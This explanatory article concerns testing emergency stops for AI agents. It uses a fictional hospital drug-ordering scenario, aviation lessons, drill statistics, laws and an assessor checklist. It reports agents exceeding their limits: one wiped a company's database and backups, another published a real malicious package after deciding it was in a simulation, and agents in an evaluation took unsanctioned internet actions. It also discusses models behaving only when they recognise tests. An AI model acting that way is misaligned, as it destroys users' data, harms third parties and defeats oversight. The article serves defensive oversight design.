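Before the 737 MAX accidents, Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would correct an unwanted stabiliser movement within seconds. Boeing had tested this in a simulator, but in 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the tests had reproduced only the stabiliser movement, not the false sensor reading that could cause it. The tests therefore left out the stall warning and the airspeed and altitude alerts that the same fault set off in the accident aircraft.

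A 2020 report by the US House transport committee describes a Boeing test pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, long enough for the outcome to be catastrophic. The usual assumption was that a pilot would respond in about four seconds.

The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider how all the alerts from a failure would affect the crew together. Regulators removed the redesigned aircraft's dependence on a quick response and changed how they tested the crew's role in handling a failure. In 2020, pilots from several countries with different levels of experience tried out the proposed training, and the FAA made simulator training compulsory for MAX pilots. A US law passed that year requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can operate critical flight controls without a pilot's command.

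The hospital could test its override by freezing the stock figures during an ordinary night shift without telling the pharmacist. This would be a better drill than asking the engineer who installed the agents to press stop, which would be the equivalent of Boeing's simulator test. Staff should know that drills take place, but not when. Someone else has to stand by to cancel the orders if the pharmacist doesn't.

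Unannounced drills may lead staff to assume that a real alarm is another drill. Holding them only occasionally helps, as does a rule that everyone treats an alarm as real until the tester says otherwise.

### Testing under load

A mechanism may work for one agent and be too slow for 60. Suppose that revoking an agent's credentials takes eight seconds, and the hospital's software does it for one agent at a time. Revoking access takes 8 seconds for one agent, 48 seconds for six and

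60 × 8 = 480 seconds, or eight minutes,

for 60. That leaves the pharmacist two of the ten minutes in which to notice the problem, work out what is wrong and cancel the orders.

The hospital could instead block network access for all the agents at once. Emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models, according to August 2026 guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, cited in Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*. The drill should then test whether the pharmacist can still use the network to cancel orders.

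The test also needs to put people under a heavy workload. The tester could stage the failure at the busiest hour, with a late delivery to deal with and several other alerts on the screen. A drill with a single clear alarm would repeat Boeing's mistake.

### Restoring service and working without AI

After a successful stop, the hospital still has to find out which orders the wholesalers accepted, correct its records and decide when to restart the agents. The drill should include all of these steps. In *Containing AI agents of chaos*, Vallas reports that an agent wiped the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds. Vallas works for a company that sells ways to disconnect systems, but the incident supports testing whether the hospital can restore its records from a backup that the agent's credentials can't reach.

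The Business Times' *Agentic AI needs an undo button* argues that how well an organisation can recover should determine how much autonomy it gives an agent. By that standard, the hospital could let agents move stock between its own shelves before letting them order expensive medicines that wholesalers won't take back.

Three US agencies published voluntary practices on 16 October 2026 for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they advise checking before a restart that the monitoring, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms all work. A normal startup doesn't confirm that they do.

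#### Proving that people can manage without it

One proposal goes further and would have chemical plants prove that they can run for 72 hours without AI. Their emergency shutdown systems already work independently of the AI, so the proof would cover safe operation rather than shutdown. Operators at the controls would have the authority to switch the AI off when specified warning signs appear, without waiting for specialists. The plant might have to reach stable manual control within 30 minutes. When the AI was switched back on, it would at first only give advice while people kept running the plant.

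The case for the proposal rests on automation's effects on skills elsewhere and on an imagined exercise in which a junior operator realises they have never run the equipment without the AI. It includes no results from a real 72-hour trial and no particular reason for choosing 72 hours. A plant would do better to base the period on how long its AI could plausibly be unavailable.

Users can lose access to an AI model without any technical fault. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, according to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*. British users lost access without warning.

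The hospital's difficulty may be the number of staff rather than their skill. Suppose the agents place 600 orders a day and a person needs four minutes for each. That is 40 hours of work a day, or five people on eight-hour shifts. Two people would leave 360 orders unplaced every day, and 1,080 by the end of the 72 hours. But if 200 of the daily orders are for critical medicines, those take about 13 hours of work, which two people can manage. The trial would also test whether they know which 200 to place first.

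### Repeating the tests

Airline pilots typically return to the simulator every six months to a year. Startups Magazine's *Why AI agents need to re-earn the license to operate* applies the same idea to agents. Scheduled tests alone aren't enough for agents, because a supplier can replace the model overnight. Eurasia Review's article calls for a reassessment after any new model, added tool, wider permission or change in how agents delegate work.

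Airlines also routinely search data from ordinary flights for signs of trouble. After the Paris incident, Air France began routinely checking its 777 flight data for dual inputs. The hospital could similarly review every real stop, recording how long it took and what continued afterwards.

Some controls get a proper test only when somebody actually uses them. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, asks organisations how long it would take to replace every credential, and when they last did so in practice rather than on paper. Australia's cyber security agency advises testing agents regularly against simulated attacks and giving them more autonomy only as confidence in the safeguards grows, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*.

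### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that each drill fails with probability p and that the drills are independent. The chance that 300 drills all succeed is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01.

If an override works in all 300 drills, testers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 1%. If the rate were above 1%, fewer than one in 20 sets of 300 drills would be free of failures. For any number of drills without a failure, dividing three by that number gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence.

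A good mechanism can easily miss this standard. One that fails once in 200 uses fails half as often as the standard allows, but it has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 300 drills. With one failure, the record supports only a rate below about 1.6%. The tester can't discard that record and start again, because repeated attempts make it easier for an inadequate mechanism to pass. A mechanism that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 drills without a failure, so in 14 attempts it is slightly more likely than not to do so at least once.

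Small tests often miss even fairly common problems. Eurasia Review's article reports an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. At that rate, there is a 43% chance that ten independent runs would include no unsanctioned actions.

| Record without a failure | Failure rate it supports with 95% confidence |
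|---|---|
| 12 independent drills | Below 22% |
| 59 independent drills | Below 5% |
| 300 independent drills | Below 1% |
| 30 scenarios, each repeated ten times with the same result | Below about 10% |
| 300 drills, if the model recognises 90% of them as tests and always behaves | Below about 10% in ordinary use |

Repeating a scenario adds no evidence if the result is always the same, so 300 drills built from 30 scenarios may provide no more evidence than 30 drills. Agents don't always respond the same way to the same input, as VentureBeat's *Intent-based chaos testing is designed for when AI behaves confidently and wrongly* points out, so repetition usually adds some evidence. But if no drill has failed, testers can't tell how much it adds, because they don't know whether failures would cluster in particular scenarios.

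Announced drills measure how well people respond when they expect a failure. No number of them can establish how often staff fail on an ordinary night. The hospital could run 300 automatic tests of the stop mechanism in a day, but monthly surprise drills would give it only 12 results a year. It therefore has much weaker evidence about its staff than about its software, and the design should allow for a slow response.

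The inference is similarly weaker if the model can recognise a test. If it recognises a share r of the drills and always stops in those, but fails at a rate f when it doesn't recognise a drill, the tester sees a failure rate of only (1 − r)f. When r is 90%, f could be almost 10% even though the observed rate is below 1%. If the model recognises every drill, a clean record provides no evidence about f.

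Models can also mistake a real environment for a simulation. During an evaluation with unintended internet access, Anthropic's Mythos 5 worked out that publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack. According to *AI security, containment and resilience* (Mafinyani, 2026), it then decided that it must be in a simulation, partly because the clocks read 2026, and published the package, which fifteen real machines installed.

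The hospital can make its drills harder to recognise by using realistic orders and no special test account. A stop that works without the agents' cooperation also reduces the problem. The agents might still look for ways round it only when they think the situation is real, so the hospital shouldn't treat a record of obedient behaviour as proof that the stop is secure.

### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of the tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

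The Act also requires developers to test high-risk systems against criteria set in advance. Those tests can't show that a particular hospital's night pharmacist will stop the agents in time. Ordering agents like these also may not count as high-risk. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

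In the US House, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* says the bill's central duty is to maintain the technical ability to halt the most powerful AI systems. A Senate bill announced in September, the AI Emergency Button Act, also aims to make shutdown possible. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track it on 16 September, though it could still go through the slower ordinary process. Neither bill had become law by early October.

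| Measure | Working control | Competent person | Proof that both work |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Required for high-risk systems | Required of the organisation using the system | Partly, through the developer's tests |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Would be required | Not part of the duty IT Brew describes | Not part of the duty IT Brew describes |
| Senate AI Emergency Button Act | Would be required | Not mentioned in either article | Not mentioned in either article |

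California comes closer to asking for proof that an override works, though so far it has only asked experts for advice. Governor Gavin Newsom's order of 18 September calls for recommendations on emergency shutoffs and on continuing independent checks that they work.

A control also needs somebody with the right to use it. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Oren Perez analysed 1,213 AI incidents and found that about 80% had no usable stop. Financial Express reports that in four out of five of those, the missing element was legal rather than technical. Collections of incidents leave out many cases in which a stop worked before anyone was harmed, so the 80% figure can't be applied to AI systems in general. It is still a good reason for an assessor to ask who may order a stop as well as whether the button works.

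### A checklist for an assessor

The results below are for the fictional hospital group.

| Question | Evidence to ask for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do the staged failures include false data, an absent supervisor and the loss of a shared system? | A list that an outsider has reviewed | Pass |
| Does each failure have a time limit based on the harm? | The calculation behind the limit | Pass: wholesalers accept cancellations for ten minutes |
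| May the person on duty stop the agents without asking anyone? | Written authority | Fail: at night, the pharmacist must first phone a manager |
| Does the stop block every agent and helper? | Records that the agents can't change | Pass: 300 varied drills without a failure |
| Does the stop cancel queued work? | The receiving systems' records | Fail: the hospital's ordering system still sends queued orders |
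| Does the stop work when the login system is down? | A drill with the login system off | Not tested |
| Do staff who have had no warning act in time? | Every response time, not just the average | Fail: one of 12 took 14 minutes |
| Does the stop work at the busiest hour? | A drill with all 60 agents | Pass: one command blocks them all |
| Could the agents recognise the drills? | A comparison of test orders with real ones | Unclear: test orders used a special account |
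| Can staff restore the records? | A restoration from a separate backup | Pass |
| Can staff work without the agents? | A 72-hour trial | Pass for critical medicines only |
| Does every significant change lead to a new test? | The dates of the last change and the last test | Pass |

The agents shouldn't send orders yet, no matter how many rows they pass. They could prepare orders for a pharmacist to check and send. That is closer to the low-risk work that the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends using agents for.

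The hospital would need only a day to give the night pharmacist authority to stop the agents. To allow for the slow response, it can change its ordering system to hold each order for 15 minutes before sending it, and to delete held orders when somebody presses stop. With the wholesalers' ten minutes, this would give the pharmacist 25 minutes, 11 more than the slowest pharmacist needed. The hospital would then have to repeat the drills, including the one with the login system off.
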